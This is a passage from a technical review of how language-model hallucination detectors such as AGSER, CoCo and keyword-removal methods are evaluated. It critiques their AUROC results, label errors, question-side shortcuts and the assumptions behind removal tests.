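| Agreement between rankings across prompt versions (higher is more stable) | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Overlap between the top five units (higher is more stable) | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Spread of credit across duplicates (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

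Sengupta and colleagues conclude that RISE suppresses redundancy better than the other methods. Their table supports this when RISE is compared with removal, but not when it is compared with attention, which spread credit the least. Another table lists a spread of only 0.06 to 0.10 for RISE, and the paper doesn't explain why the two tables differ.

In a second test, with overlapping passages and 30 examples, attention did much worse than RISE. But RISE and removal had the same results on both measures, down to the last digit, which suggests that in this test RISE was the same calculation as removing one unit at a time.

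The formula has the same weakness as single deletions. If two units are exact duplicates, both score zero because neither adds anything to the other, as the paper proves. This conflicts with the paper's opening example, in which two people give the same directions to a café and the first is supposed to receive the credit while the second receives almost none.

In one representative prompt, attribution by removal gave 0.92 of the credit to the question, 0.08 to one of the three passages and none to the other two. A model can't answer a question it hasn't received, so if a split-and-rerun test breaks up the question, the answer may change for a reason unrelated to the evidence. RISE gave the question almost no credit, but it gave the system instruction 0.27, more than it gave two of the passages, so it didn't clearly isolate the evidence either.

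### When the naive reading is valid

The naive reading is that an answer came from the text the tester kept if it survives, and from the text the tester removed if it is lost. This reading is valid under three conditions.

First, the model must be unable to answer without the text. The tester can check for knowledge leakage by asking each question without the text and discarding every item the model gets right. Questions with few possible answers need more care, because a model that knows nothing still gets about half of yes-or-no questions right by guessing. AGSER can't meet this condition when the prompt is only a question.

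Second, the evidence must appear only once, or the tester must remove every copy together. Finding the copies is hard. Yuan and colleagues built a detector that uses a model to check whether each candidate passage states the same fact, but it found only about half of the pages with copies. A cruder rule, masking every block that contains the key number or phrase, removed the answer more reliably. But it masked three times as much of the page, and only 27% of the extra blocks were real copies. If the answer needs several facts, each must meet this condition, and the salient part must contain all of them for the answer to stay the same.

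Third, the altered prompt must still be a normal prompt, with a complete question and readable text. Otherwise the answer may change only because such text was rare in the model's training data. A useful control is to remove an equal amount of irrelevant text. When Yuan and colleagues did this, at most about 10% of the answers changed.

If a model gives the same answer when it sees only the evidence, and no longer gives it when the evidence is removed, then the answer depended on that evidence. The model may still have misread the evidence, so a tester who wants to call the answer grounded must also check that the text supports it.

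## How well the scores match labelled errors

Meeting those three conditions takes a lot of work, and researchers usually evaluate detectors more simply. They collect answers that a person or program has labelled right or wrong, and check whether the detector gives worse scores to the wrong ones.

### AGSER's results

Liu and colleagues tested AGSER on three sets of questions from Yehuda and colleagues. The Books and Movies sets contain 3,000 questions each, and the Global Country Information set contains 181. Typical questions ask who wrote a book and when, who acted in the film *Jumanji*, and what the capital of France is. Four open models answered them: Llama2-7b and Llama2-13b from 2023, and Llama3-8b and Qwen2.5-14b from 2024.

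The comparison included the established detectors SelfCheckGPT and InterrogateLLM, as well as INSIDE, which samples several answers and measures how widely they spread as vectors. A fourth method, SBERT, was a crude baseline. It uses a small embedding model to measure how similar the text of the answer is to the text of the question, and never runs the tested model again. The AUROCs for the two Llama2 models were:

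| Model and questions | SBERT | SelfCheckGPT | INSIDE | InterrogateLLM | AGSER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b, Books | 0.459 | 0.783 | 0.776 | 0.819 | 0.859 |
| Llama2-7b, Movies | 0.519 | 0.811 | 0.832 | 0.891 | 0.935 |
| Llama2-7b, countries | 0.957 | 0.790 | 0.837 | 0.961 | 0.974 |
| Llama2-13b, Books | 0.573 | 0.751 | 0.771 | 0.804 | 0.810 |
| Llama2-13b, Movies | 0.539 | 0.794 | 0.811 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
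| Llama2-13b, countries | 0.960 | 0.885 | 0.913 | 0.966 | 0.988 |

With Llama3-8b, AGSER scored 0.895 on Books, 0.852 on Movies and 0.986 on the country questions. With Qwen2.5-14b, it scored 0.776, 0.860 and 0.808. AGSER beat every other method in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, all except Llama3-8b on the country questions, where another method scored higher.

The lead over InterrogateLLM is fairly small, and it depends on how AGSER combines attention from different layers. Liu and colleagues compared five options. The average AUROC across all models and question sets ranged from 0.794 with the first layer alone to 0.886 when averaging all layers, the option they adopted. They used every question for testing, so they had no separate set for making this choice. With the middle layer alone, AGSER's average for Llama2-7b drops from 0.923 to 0.876, below InterrogateLLM's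 0.890, and the two methods tie at 0.871 for Llama2-13b.

The country questions are a weak test. With the three Llama models, SBERT scored between 0.957 and 0.969 on them, well above SelfCheckGPT. An embedding model probably places "France" close to "Paris", so its similarity scores can catch some factual errors. But with Qwen2.5-14b, SBERT scored 0.505, no better than guessing.

Llama3-8b also got oddly many of these questions wrong. The proportions that Liu and colleagues report for it fit only one division of the 181 answers, 40 right and 141 wrong. A model of this size from 2024 should be able to name most national capitals, which suggests that something other than a lack of knowledge, such as the prompt format or the marking, caused many of the errors. With only 40 right answers, moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the AUROC by 0.025, which is more than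 most of AGSER's margins over InterrogateLLM on this set.

### What each part contributes

An ablation removes one component of a method to see how much it matters. Liu and colleagues scored the answers using only the salient rerun, and then using only the non-salient rerun. Averaged over the three question sets, the AUROCs were:

| Model | Full score | Salient part only | Non-salient part only |
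|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 0.923 | 0.915 | 0.566 |
| Llama2-13b | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.596 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.911 | 0.906 | 0.540 |
| Qwen2.5-14b | 0.815 | 0.804 | 0.598 |

Leaving out the non-salient rerun lowers the overall average only from 0.886 to 0.879. The largest loss for any model is about 1.4%, and on Books with Llama2-13b the salient part alone did slightly better than the full score. Based on these figures, a tester could skip the non-salient rerun, one of AGSER's two extra runs, with almost no loss in detection performance, although Liu and colleagues call both parts necessary.

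The non-salient rerun alone averaged 0.575, not far above guessing, because nearly every answer changes when the model sees only the non-salient words. In the pilot results for Llama3-8b on Books, the similarity between the original and new answers was below 0.25 for all the right answers and 98.6% of the wrong ones.

Some arithmetic shows where the small remaining signal comes from. If a share p of the wrong answers stands out from all the right ones, and everything else ties, then:

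AUROC = 0.5 + p/2

For Llama2-7b on Books, 15.5% of the wrong answers had a similarity of 0.25 or more, and no right answer did. That gives an AUROC of about 0.58, close to the reported 0.572. Most of these wrong answers had similarities between 0.25 and 0.5, which two texts can reach without agreeing on much. "Larry Katzenstein, in 1998" and "Michael Stephenson, in 2007" reach 0.25 because both contain the word "in".

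The ablation is evidence against the idea that an answer which survives without the salient words must come from memory. The questions came with no document, so the correct answers came from memory, apart from lucky guesses. Yet in the pilot with Llama2-7b on Books, no correct answer came close to surviving the removal of the salient words. A model needs a cue to recall a fact, and in these questions the cue is usually the title.

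The remembered answers therefore tended to stay the same when the prompt contained only the salient part and to change when it contained only the rest. On the naive reading, this pattern is a sign of grounding. The few answers that stayed the same without the salient words were wrong. In the printed examples, they were names such as Mark P. O. Morford, which the model also gave for unrelated books. The non-salient rerun seems to detect stock replies more than remembered facts.

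What remains mostly tests whether the model gives the same answer to a shortened version of the question. Which words are kept still matters, since the score was 0.794 with one layer and 0.886 with another. But a good choice may help mainly by keeping the title in the question, so the model can recall the same fact.

### Three published failures

Liu and colleagues describe three answers that AGSER misjudged. In two of them, the model's original answer was right, but the split changed the question:

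- Asked for the author and year of *Nights in Rodanthe*, the model answered "Nicholas Sparks, in 2002". The salient part was "Nights in Rodanthe, what year?", which no longer asks for an author. The model replied "In 2002", and the similarity was only 0.4.
- Asked who acted in the 1944 film *House of Frankenstein*, the model named Boris Karloff, J. Carrol Naish and Lon Chaney Jr. The salient part was "What actors played in the 1944 movie?" Without a title, the model named Peter Lorre, another actor of the period, and the similarity was 0.24.

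Both replies reasonably answered the questions the model received. "In 2002" is exactly right for the first, and the second has no single right answer. AGSER marked down two correct answers because of a fault in the split.

The third case is the wrong date for *Who Moved My Cheese?* The model repeated its original answer, including the wrong year, when given only the salient part. The similarity was 0.99, so the false answer appeared reliable. Liu and colleagues attribute such errors to inaccurate memories of less commonly mentioned facts, such as publication years. A better split would not help here, because the words that identify the book also trigger the false memory.

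The labels throughout the benchmark record whether an answer is true, and the model had no document to consult. The average AUROC of 0.886 therefore measures how well AGSER separates true answers from false ones when the model answers from memory. It can't measure whether a model relies on a supplied document.

### Errors in the labels

Mistakes in the labels change a detector's AUROC even if the detector stays the same. Suppose that a share a of the answers labelled wrong are really right, and a share b of the answers labelled right are really wrong. If these mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores, then:

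observed AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

In an extreme case, Valjakka and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to label 300 answers from Mistral-7B under the faithfulness rule, which counts a claim as a hallucination if the reference answer doesn't support it. GPT-5.4 marked 297 answers as hallucinations, but the human annotator had accepted 144 of them. Here a is 144/297, or 0.48, and b is zero, so a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would appear to score about 0.71. Under the factual rule, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 40 answers and missed 17 hallucinations.

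Random labelling mistakes pull the AUROC towards 0.5, but labelling mistakes that follow the same pattern as the detector can push it up. *The Illusion of Progress* scored six detectors with two sets of labels. The first set counted an answer as wrong if its Rouge-L overlap with the reference was below 0.3, and the second came from GPT-4o-mini as judge. One of the detectors was EigenScore, the scoring method behind INSIDE, which is one of AGSER's rivals. On questions that people had typed into Google, answered by Mistral-7B, its AUROC fell from 0.873 with the Rouge-L labels to 0.669 with the judge's labels.

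The score for perplexity, which measures how improbable the model found its own answer, fell from 0.852 to 0.584 on the same questions. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides by the new score, but the drop is 31% of the old score. The change of labels didn't lower every detector's score. For example, one entropy measure's average rose from 0.547 to 0.617 with Llama-3.1-8B.

Answer length probably explains much of the inflation. A long answer shares only a small fraction of its words with a short reference, so labels based on Rouge-L tend to count it as wrong even when it is correct. EigenScore also rises with length, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.89 for the two models tested, so both the label and the detector depended on length. Length also helps somewhat to predict errors under the judge's labels, because wrong answers tended to be longer. When Mistral-7B had five sample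 answers in its prompt, answer length alone gave an average AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.694 for EigenScore.

Changing the cut-off doesn't make word-overlap labels reliable. At 0.3, Rouge-L labelled many correct answers as wrong. Valjakka and colleagues chose the cut-offs that best matched human labels, between 0.03 and 0.07, but Rouge-L then mostly erred by missing wrong answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they chose the cut-off on separate answers, Rouge-L's agreement with the human annotator was only 0.35 to 0.47, compared with 0.81 between two people.

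These findings don't show that AGSER's results are inflated. AGSER uses Rouge-L to compare a model's answers with one another, and the labels came from the rules that Yehuda and colleagues had set for each dataset. But longer answers have more words that can change when the model is rerun, so length could affect the score. Liu and colleagues didn't include answer length among the methods they compared with AGSER, though it would be an easy check to add.

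### What the question gives away

A detector can also do well by recognising which questions are hard. To measure this effect, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used SBERT to turn each question into a vector and trained a classifier to predict from that vector whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier was given neither the answer nor any of Llama's internal states, but it still reached AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets.

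Seo and colleagues identify several clues in the questions that help predict whether an answer will be labelled wrong. If a model is weak in history, "wrong" is a good guess for any history question. Yes-or-no questions are easier to get right by luck than open ones. Some answer keys are also incomplete. One lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so other correct answers count as errors. A classifier can learn which kinds of question have this problem.

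Removing some of these clues lowered the question-only AUROC. In the ParaRel dataset, it fell from 0.826 to 0.576 when the training and test questions came from different subject areas. In HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, it fell to 0.554 when yes-or-no questions were removed.

Detectors that read the tested model's internal state also scored lower. The AUROC of one fell from 0.888 to 0.703 on ParaRel. However, its lead over the question-only classifier grew from 0.06 to 0.13, so it was also using information specific to the model. How much that information contributed is uncertain, because subtracting one AUROC from another assumes that the contributions of the two kinds of information add up.

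AGSER doesn't train on labelled answers, so it can't learn such clues from them, but its score may still depend on how difficult the question is. The title of a Stephen King novel probably appears far more often in a model's training data than that of an obscure thriller. The model is then more likely both to name the novel's author correctly and to identify the book from a clipped question. If so, AGSER partly ranks books by fame. That would help flag errors, but a high AUROC would be weaker evidence of how the model produced a particular answer.

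A classifier trained only on the Books questions would give some idea of the size of this effect. The SBERT baseline doesn't, because it isn't trained on the labels and it compares the question with the answer.

### Errors about the world and errors about the input

A detector that works on one kind of error may fail on another. *The Map of Misbelief* distinguishes two kinds. An extrinsic hallucination is an output that the model's training data doesn't support, such as a made-up fact about a person who never existed. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the supplied text or goes beyond it. If a passage says that Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, that answer is an intrinsic hallucination even though it is true.

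The study tested six open models on separate datasets for extrinsic and intrinsic errors. The extrinsic datasets contained questions based on Wikipedia and prompts about invented entities. The intrinsic datasets contained passages that contradict known facts, passages that contradict themselves, and questions whose answers aren't in the passage. Methods that sample several answers were effective on extrinsic errors but generally failed on intrinsic ones. Measuring attention to the input worked better on intrinsic errors.

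The attention method computes a running confidence for each token of the answer:

c_t = α · p_t + (1 − α) · a_t · c_(t−1)

p_t is the probability the model gave to token t, c_(t−1) is the confidence carried over from the previous token, and α sets the balance between them. In the version suited to intrinsic errors, a_t is the average attention from the current token to the input tokens. If the model attends little to the input, a_t is small and the confidence falls.

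Sampling probably fails on intrinsic errors because a model can ignore the passage in every sample. In the Google example, the model could give the remembered date, 1998, every time. A split-and-rerun test could fail in the same way, since a salient part containing "Google" and "founded" might be enough for the model to answer 1998 again. AGSER's published results don't show whether this happens, because all of its questions test knowledge of the world.

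*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using the same answers and labels for every method. The detectors included resampling methods such as SelfCheckGPT, measures based on token probabilities, and classifiers that use the model's internal state. They did not include AGSER, any other split-and-rerun method, or InterrogateLLM, so the results do not independently confirm AGSER's lead.

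The results show how much a detector's score depends on the setting. EigenScore averaged between 0.59 and 0.65 on the question-answering sets, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues reported 0.771 to 0.913 for INSIDE with the Llama2 models. The questions, models and labels all differ, so neither range is wrong, but a user can't assume that either will hold elsewhere.

EigenScore did even worse on tasks with a supplied document, scoring between 0.53 and 0.57 on answers written from retrieved passages. The best detector for each model scored between 0.70 and 0.84 on those answers, and it was always a classifier trained on the model's internal state. On summaries, no detector reached 0.70 with any of the four main models.

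In *OpenHalDet*, GPT-4o-mini labelled each response either correct or hallucinated, using whatever context and reference answers the task supplied. This is a weakness for questions about reliance on the input, because a true statement that the document doesn't contain is hard to classify as either.

### Scoring summaries by masking the source

Summarisation researchers have long used labels that record whether the source document supports a summary, rather than whether the summary is true. One of their early methods, a score called CoCo, closely resembles half of a split-and-rerun test. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation*. They reasoned that a summariser can take a word from the document or from language habits learned in training, and that words that come from those habits are more likely to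 be unsupported. For example, if "green leaves" was common in the training text, a model might write it when summarising a document about red maple leaves.

CoCo has four steps:

1. Pick out the key words of the summary, such as nouns and verbs.
2. Mask the parts of the document that are relevant to those words.
3. Give a summarisation model the full document and then the masked one, and each time record the probability it assigns to each key word of the existing summary.
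4. Average the fall in probability over the key words.

With X for the document, X′ for the masked document and Y′ for the set of key words, the formula is:

CoCo = (1/|Y′|) · Σ [P(y_t | X, earlier words) − P(y_t | X′, earlier words)]

This is the same subtraction as comprehensiveness, applied to each key word. An empty document is the simplest comparison, but it was so unlike the model's usual input that the model gave almost no probability to any word of the summary. Xie and colleagues therefore masked only the relevant parts in most versions. Masking whole sentences worked best on two of their three datasets. If the mask is too small, the model can guess the missing words from their surroundings.

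They compared the scores with people's ratings of how consistent each summary was with its document, using the Pearson correlation, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one:

| Dataset | CoCo, masking sentences | Best earlier method | Rouge-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| 239 summaries from the XSum news dataset | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
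| 1,200 summaries from SummEval | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

CoCo did better than the earlier methods on all three datasets, but its scores matched the labelled errors only loosely. The scores accounted for about 35% of the variation in the labels on the first dataset and only 6% on the second, as measured by the squared correlation.

In one example, a news report said that Tiger Woods had practised at Augusta National on Monday, and the summary began "The American completed 11 holes". CoCo gave "Augusta" a score of 0.41 and "Monday" 0.63, but "American" only 0.03. Xie and colleagues count "American" as an error because the report doesn't give Woods's nationality, though the word is true and would pass under the factual rule. The low score fits their explanation that the model supplied the word from its training.

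But a low score has another possible cause. A CoCo score of 0.03 for "American" could mean that the word's probability fell from 0.90 to 0.87, which would suggest that the model could supply the word without the document. It could also mean that the probability fell from 0.04 to 0.01, in which case the model gave the word a low probability both times.

CoCo also gives little information about how a particular model wrote its summary. Xie and colleagues used a separate model to compute the probabilities so that the score wouldn't inherit the biases of the summary's author. This means the method can score any summary, including one written by a person. But the fall in probability then measures how much the scoring model needs the document to predict the words, and the summary's author may have got them from somewhere else.

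### Attention in retrieval systems

Later work on retrieval has looked inside the model that writes the answer. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) studied systems that retrieve facts from a knowledge graph, a database of short statements such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001". They gave a model about 20 such statements and a question about films. They then measured the average attention from the answer to the statements linking the question to the correct answer, and subtracted the attention to everything else.

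Right answers had slightly lower values for attention to the evidence than wrong answers, although they should have had higher ones if strong attention were a sign of a grounded answer. As a detector, this measure had an AUROC of 0.550 with Llama2-7b and 0.507 with Qwen2.5-7B. A second measure compared the model's internal vectors for the answer with its vectors for the retrieved facts. Together, the two measures had AUROCs of 0.657 and 0.673, respectively.

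The full detector scored much higher, 0.833 and 0.851, but only after Li, Han and colleagues added surface features such as answer length, repeated words and the number of commas. These features account for most of the improvement over guessing, perhaps partly because of how the answers were labelled. An answer counted as truthful if it matched the expected answer exactly or shared enough words with it, and a long answer can fail that test because of its extra words. A detector that counts words and commas could then predict the label without detecting any failure to use the evidence.

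In this study, the amount of attention on the relevant facts barely predicted whether the answer was right. That is a reason for caution about tests that use attention to choose the salient part, although the study didn't test a split itself, because the model always received all the retrieved facts.

### From labels to reliance

A score that agrees with labelled errors can help users decide which answers to check, but how much it helps depends on how often the model is wrong. In the pilot with Llama2-7b on Books, 81% of the right answers and 13% of the wrong ones had a similarity of at least 0.5 in the salient rerun. If a user accepts every answer at or above that level and half of the model's answers are right, about 86% of the accepted answers will be right. If only one in ten of the model's answers is right, about 41% of the accepted answers will be. The AUROC is the same in both cases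 because it compares right answers with wrong ones and doesn't depend on how many there are of each.

A date copied from the prompt and one the model remembered get the same label for truth or support, so these labels can't show where an answer came from. Even a perfect AUROC on them would not show that a score separates the two cases.

Labels that record whether the document supports a statement are more relevant to whether an answer depends on the input, because an unsupported statement can't have been copied faithfully from the document. But they can't show whether a supported answer came from the document or from the model's training. That requires labels that record the answer's source, like those in Abbas and colleagues' experiment with edited passages.

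## Experiments that remove one influential keyword

A wrong answer can depend heavily on the prompt. In an example from *When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a model must decide whether a musician is Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart. The prompt links the musician to Warner Bros. Records, which fits both men, and adds that he was not associated with the All-Stars. Clapton was associated with them, so the answer should be Stewart, but the model answers "Eric Clapton".

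Tong and colleagues suggest that the model's training text linked the record label more strongly with Clapton than with Stewart. If so, the label's name would be the cause of the error, and removing it could change the answer. A naive reading would count that change in the answer's favour, because it would show that the answer depended on the important words.

AGSER removes at least a third of a question at once, which makes it hard to see the effect of any one word. Tong and colleagues instead remove a single keyword and measure which of the two answers the model moves towards.

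### Knowing a fact and failing to use it

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built the main set of questions, ScientistQA, in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Each of its 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. The model must choose between the two names. It also answers two separate short questions, called probes, about whether the deciding fact fits each person. A model that passes both probes but picks the wrong scientist has the knowledge it needs but fails to use it.

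Recent models often do this. Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to low reasoning effort, got 23.9% of the questions wrong, and in 61% of those cases it had passed both probes. Across eight combinations of model and reasoning effort, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the highest error rate fell to 3.4%, and six of the eight combinations made no errors. The models compared the scientists more reliably when the facts were in the prompt than when they had to recall them.

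In all eight combinations, the model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, so fame doesn't explain the errors. Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from a link between a particular person and a particular attribute, such as an award.

Earlier studies described similar failures. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, give the example of a request for female researchers in deep learning that produces the name of Yoshua Bengio, a man. They say that condition A overshadows condition B when the model's answer y has about the same probability with or without B:

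p(y | A, B) ≈ p(y | A)

In this removal test, a stable answer is a bad sign. If removing "female" changes nothing, the model ignored a word it needed. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) describes the same failure in terms of tokens, in which two facts share most of their wording and the model suppresses the few tokens that distinguish the rarer one.

In *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) studied words that trigger a wrong answer. Their model wrongly named Elton John as a successful singer born in New York. Adding a sentence saying that the singer had never watched *The Lion King*, a film Elton John wrote songs for, made that answer more likely. Sun and colleagues also searched one open model's training text and found that a trigger reproduced an error more often when the two had frequently appeared in the same documents (a correlation of 0.72).

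### The latent-key model

Tong and colleagues adapt a model of this competition from Hu and colleagues. A key is an association learned in training that a prompt can activate and that leads to a particular answer. It is latent because nobody observes it directly. In the example, the right key, k_r, leads to Stewart, and the wrong key, k_w, leads to Clapton. If x_q is the content of the question and z is the rest of the prompt, the probability of an answer y is:

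P(y | z, x_q) = Σ_k P(k | z, x_q) · P(y | z, x_q, k)

For each key, this multiplies the chance that the model follows the key by the chance that the key leads to y, and then adds up the results. If the model knows the relevant facts, each key leads almost always to its own answer, so the odds between the answers are nearly the odds between the keys. Bayes' rule splits those odds into two factors:

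P(y_r | z, x_q) / P(y_w | z, x_q) ∝ [π(k_r) / π(k_w)] × [P_pre(x_q | k_r) / P_pre(x_q | k_w)]

Here π(k) is how common a key was in training, and P_pre(x_q | k) is how strongly training linked the question's content with that key. Suppose Clapton's key was twice as common as Stewart's, but the question's content was three times as likely with Stewart's key. The odds are then 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 to 1 in Stewart's favour. If the content were equally likely with both keys, the odds would be 2 to 1 in Clapton's favour.

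The formula assumes that the rest of the prompt favours neither key, and that the question favours each key according to how often the two occurred together in training.

The second assumption is hard to accept for a question that contains "not". The name "All-Stars" probably appeared more often with Clapton than with Stewart, so by co-occurrence alone, the clue that rules Clapton out would also favor him. A model that answers correctly must account for the negation, and the formula has no separate term for that. The formula is more useful for predicting how the odds will shift when the keywords or the training text change than for predicting which answer the model will give.

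### The effect of a single keyword

To measure the effect of a keyword, Tong and colleagues first compute the margin between the wrong and right names:

m(x) = ℓ(y_w | x) − ℓ(y_r | x)

ℓ is the average log probability per token of a name, so a positive margin means that the model leans towards the wrong person. They then neutralise the keyword by replacing its embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens, with the average over the vocabulary. The keyword's effect is the change in the margin:

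u_k = m(x) − m(x∖k)

A positive effect means that the keyword favoured the wrong person. As a control, they do the same to another span with the same number of tokens, preferably from the same part of the question. The control can't overlap a keyword or contain a candidate's name, a negation or an instruction.

The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and only those ScientistQA questions for which the probes showed that the model had the facts. The keywords named awards, places of education, fields, occupations and positions. Their average effect was 0.500 for the 612 right answers and 0.453 for the 454 wrong ones, compared with 0.000 and 0.037 for the controls. If both names have four tokens, a shift of 0.5 multiplies the odds between them by e^(4 × 0.5), or about 7.4.

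Right answers therefore depended on single keywords about as much as wrong answers did. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.443 to 0.560 and 0.388 to 0.524). A tester can't tell whether an answer is right just from its sensitivity to a keyword.

Tong and colleagues averaged the signed effects and then dropped the sign of the result, so one keyword with an effect of +1 and another with −1 would average to zero. These averages may therefore understate how far a typical keyword moves the margin, and a control average near zero could result from opposite effects cancelling out. Without the sign, the figures also don't show which person the keywords favoured on average.

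Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, find that confident errors are more sensitive than facts, but they measure how the gradient changes when they add random noise to the embeddings of the whole question. They define "stubborn" hallucinations as errors whose output probabilities, like those of well-learned facts, barely change under small disturbances. The difference they report is in the gradient, so a test that only compares answers would not detect it.

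Tong and colleagues also checked whether each keyword was tied to one person. They asked the model to describe each of the two candidates 20 times and counted how often the keyword appeared. It appeared more often in descriptions of the person whose profile supplied it, by 32 percentage points for right answers and 34 for wrong ones. They take this as evidence that an attribute shared by two people can still favour one of them. But according to their appendix, they kept attributes that distinguish one profile from the other, so a model that had simply learned who won which award would produce the same result.

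### Changing how often the model sees an association

A link between a keyword and an answer could have many origins, so Tong and colleagues created some links themselves. They invented 50 pairs of people and continued training three small models of about 3 billion parameters each on 40 sentences per person, some of which connected the person with one of two invented institutions. At the lowest setting, each person appeared twice with each institution. At the highest, one member of a pair appeared 28 times with the first institution and twice with the second, and these counts were reversed for the other member.

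The test prompt then supplied short biographies of both people and mentioned the same institution in each, so the institution couldn't help to tell them apart. The figures below show how much further the model leaned towards the wrong person when the shared institution was the one it had mostly seen with that person, rather than the one it had mostly seen with the right person:

| Model | Equal exposure | Halfway | Greatest imbalance |
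|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.028 | 0.131 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.064 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.013 | 0.095 | 0.564 |

Tong and colleagues repeated the experiment three times per model, and the preference rose with the imbalance in all nine runs. This is good evidence that the frequency of an association can cause a later preference, even when the prompt contains the relevant facts about both people. But the size of the effect varied widely, and the figures don't show how many answers changed.

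The experiment doesn't clearly separate the two factors in the formula. Tong and colleagues present it as a test of the first factor, how common a key is. But every person had 40 sentences at every setting, and the experiment varied how often a person appeared with a particular institution. That seems to test the second factor, the link between the question's content and the key, at least as much as the first.

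Zhang and colleagues had found a similar pattern by training models on conflicting groups of examples, one more common than the other. They counted an error when a model gave the common group's answer to a question from the rare group, and they measured the error rate relative to how well the model had learned the common answer. On questions about when events happened, Llama-2-7B's error rate was 45.7% when the common group outnumbered the rare one by 10 to 1, and 70.5% at 100 to 1.

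### Keywords that pull in opposite directions

The direction of a keyword's effect might separate right answers from wrong ones even if its strength doesn't. Tong and colleagues took up to six keywords from each ScientistQA question, including words such as "not", and neutralised every combination of them, up to 64 per question. They call two keywords "competing" if one moves the margin towards the right person and the other moves it towards the wrong person, each by more than 0.10.

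Competing keywords made up 19.3% of pairs for wrong answers and 13.7% for right answers. The difference is modest but probably real, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 8.7 percentage points. Redundant pairs, whose joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, were about equally common in the two groups, at 9.2% and 9.5%. Most pairs fitted none of the categories.

A second experiment checked whether competing keywords change the written answer as well as the margin. Tong and colleagues chose 91 wrong answers with strongly competing keywords, neutralised one or both, and generated ten new answers each time with some randomness:

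| Keyword neutralised | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 60.9% |
| The one favouring the wrong person | 52.4% | 44.7% |
| The one favouring the right person | 15.4% | 83.5% |
| Both | 25.9% | 70.5% |

Neutralising a random span of the same length as the misleading keyword left the right answer at 38.0%, so the rise to 52.4% came from removing that particular keyword. Neutralising both keywords made the answers worse, about as bad as neutralising two random spans (27.7%). A test that removes a large part of the question could easily remove both keywords and miss the improvement from removing only the misleading one.

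This is the study's most direct evidence that one word can cause a wrong answer. But the questions were chosen for their strong competition, so the result doesn't show how many errors have this cause. It also doesn't give a way to correct answers, because a user who doesn't know whether an answer is right can't tell which keyword is misleading.

### Two rounds of removal

Tong and colleagues built a detector that looks at what the model does after it loses its most influential words. It works as follows:

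1. Take the model's answer and a rival answer, and compute the margin between them.
2. Divide the prompt into spans of two words, neutralise each span in turn, and record how the margin changes.
3. Delete the span with the largest effect from the text.
4. Repeat step 2 on the shortened prompt, with the same two answers.
5. Give the five largest effects from each round, together with the model's internal states, to a classifier trained on answers labelled right or wrong.

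The experiments include a second round because right and wrong answers should react differently to the deletion. If the answer is wrong and the deleted span was misleading, the right keyword can now determine the answer. The model then moves towards the rival answer, and the words that support the rival should have strong effects in the second round. If the answer is right, the deletion removes the evidence for it without creating an equally strong case for the rival, so the model's prediction becomes uncertain and the remaining words should have weaker effects.

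In one example, the model wrongly preferred Peter Higgs to Stephen Hawking by a margin of 0.67. The phrase "received an honorary doctorate" was pushing it towards Higgs, and without the phrase it preferred Hawking by 0.33. In another question, the model correctly preferred Shinya Yamanaka by 1.63. Removing a phrase about the Gairdner, a Canadian medical prize, cut his lead to 0.01 but did not reverse the preference.

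### How well the detector works

The detector's AUROCs with three models were:

| Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistQA, facts known | 0.910 | 0.822 | 0.861 |
| ScientistQA, all questions | 0.794 | 0.739 | 0.720 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.949 | 0.964 | 0.909 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 0.919 | 0.968 | 0.907 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 0.747 | 0.744 | 0.760 |

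The drop from 0.910 to 0.794 fits the theory, since removing a misleading word can't produce a correct answer if the model lacks the facts. On the questions where Llama had the facts, the resampling method SelfCheckGPT scored only 0.593, presumably because Llama often repeated the same error. A fact-checking model that compared both answers with the scientists' full profiles scored 0.926, higher than keyword removal, but it needs a reliable source to check against.

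The high scores are weaker evidence for the two-round explanation than they seem. Tong and colleagues tested reduced versions of the detector on the questions where Llama had the facts:

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full detector | about 0.91 |
| First round only | 0.886 |
| Internal states, with nothing removed | 0.894 |
| Random spans instead of the most influential ones | 0.889 |
| Original margin only | 0.653 |

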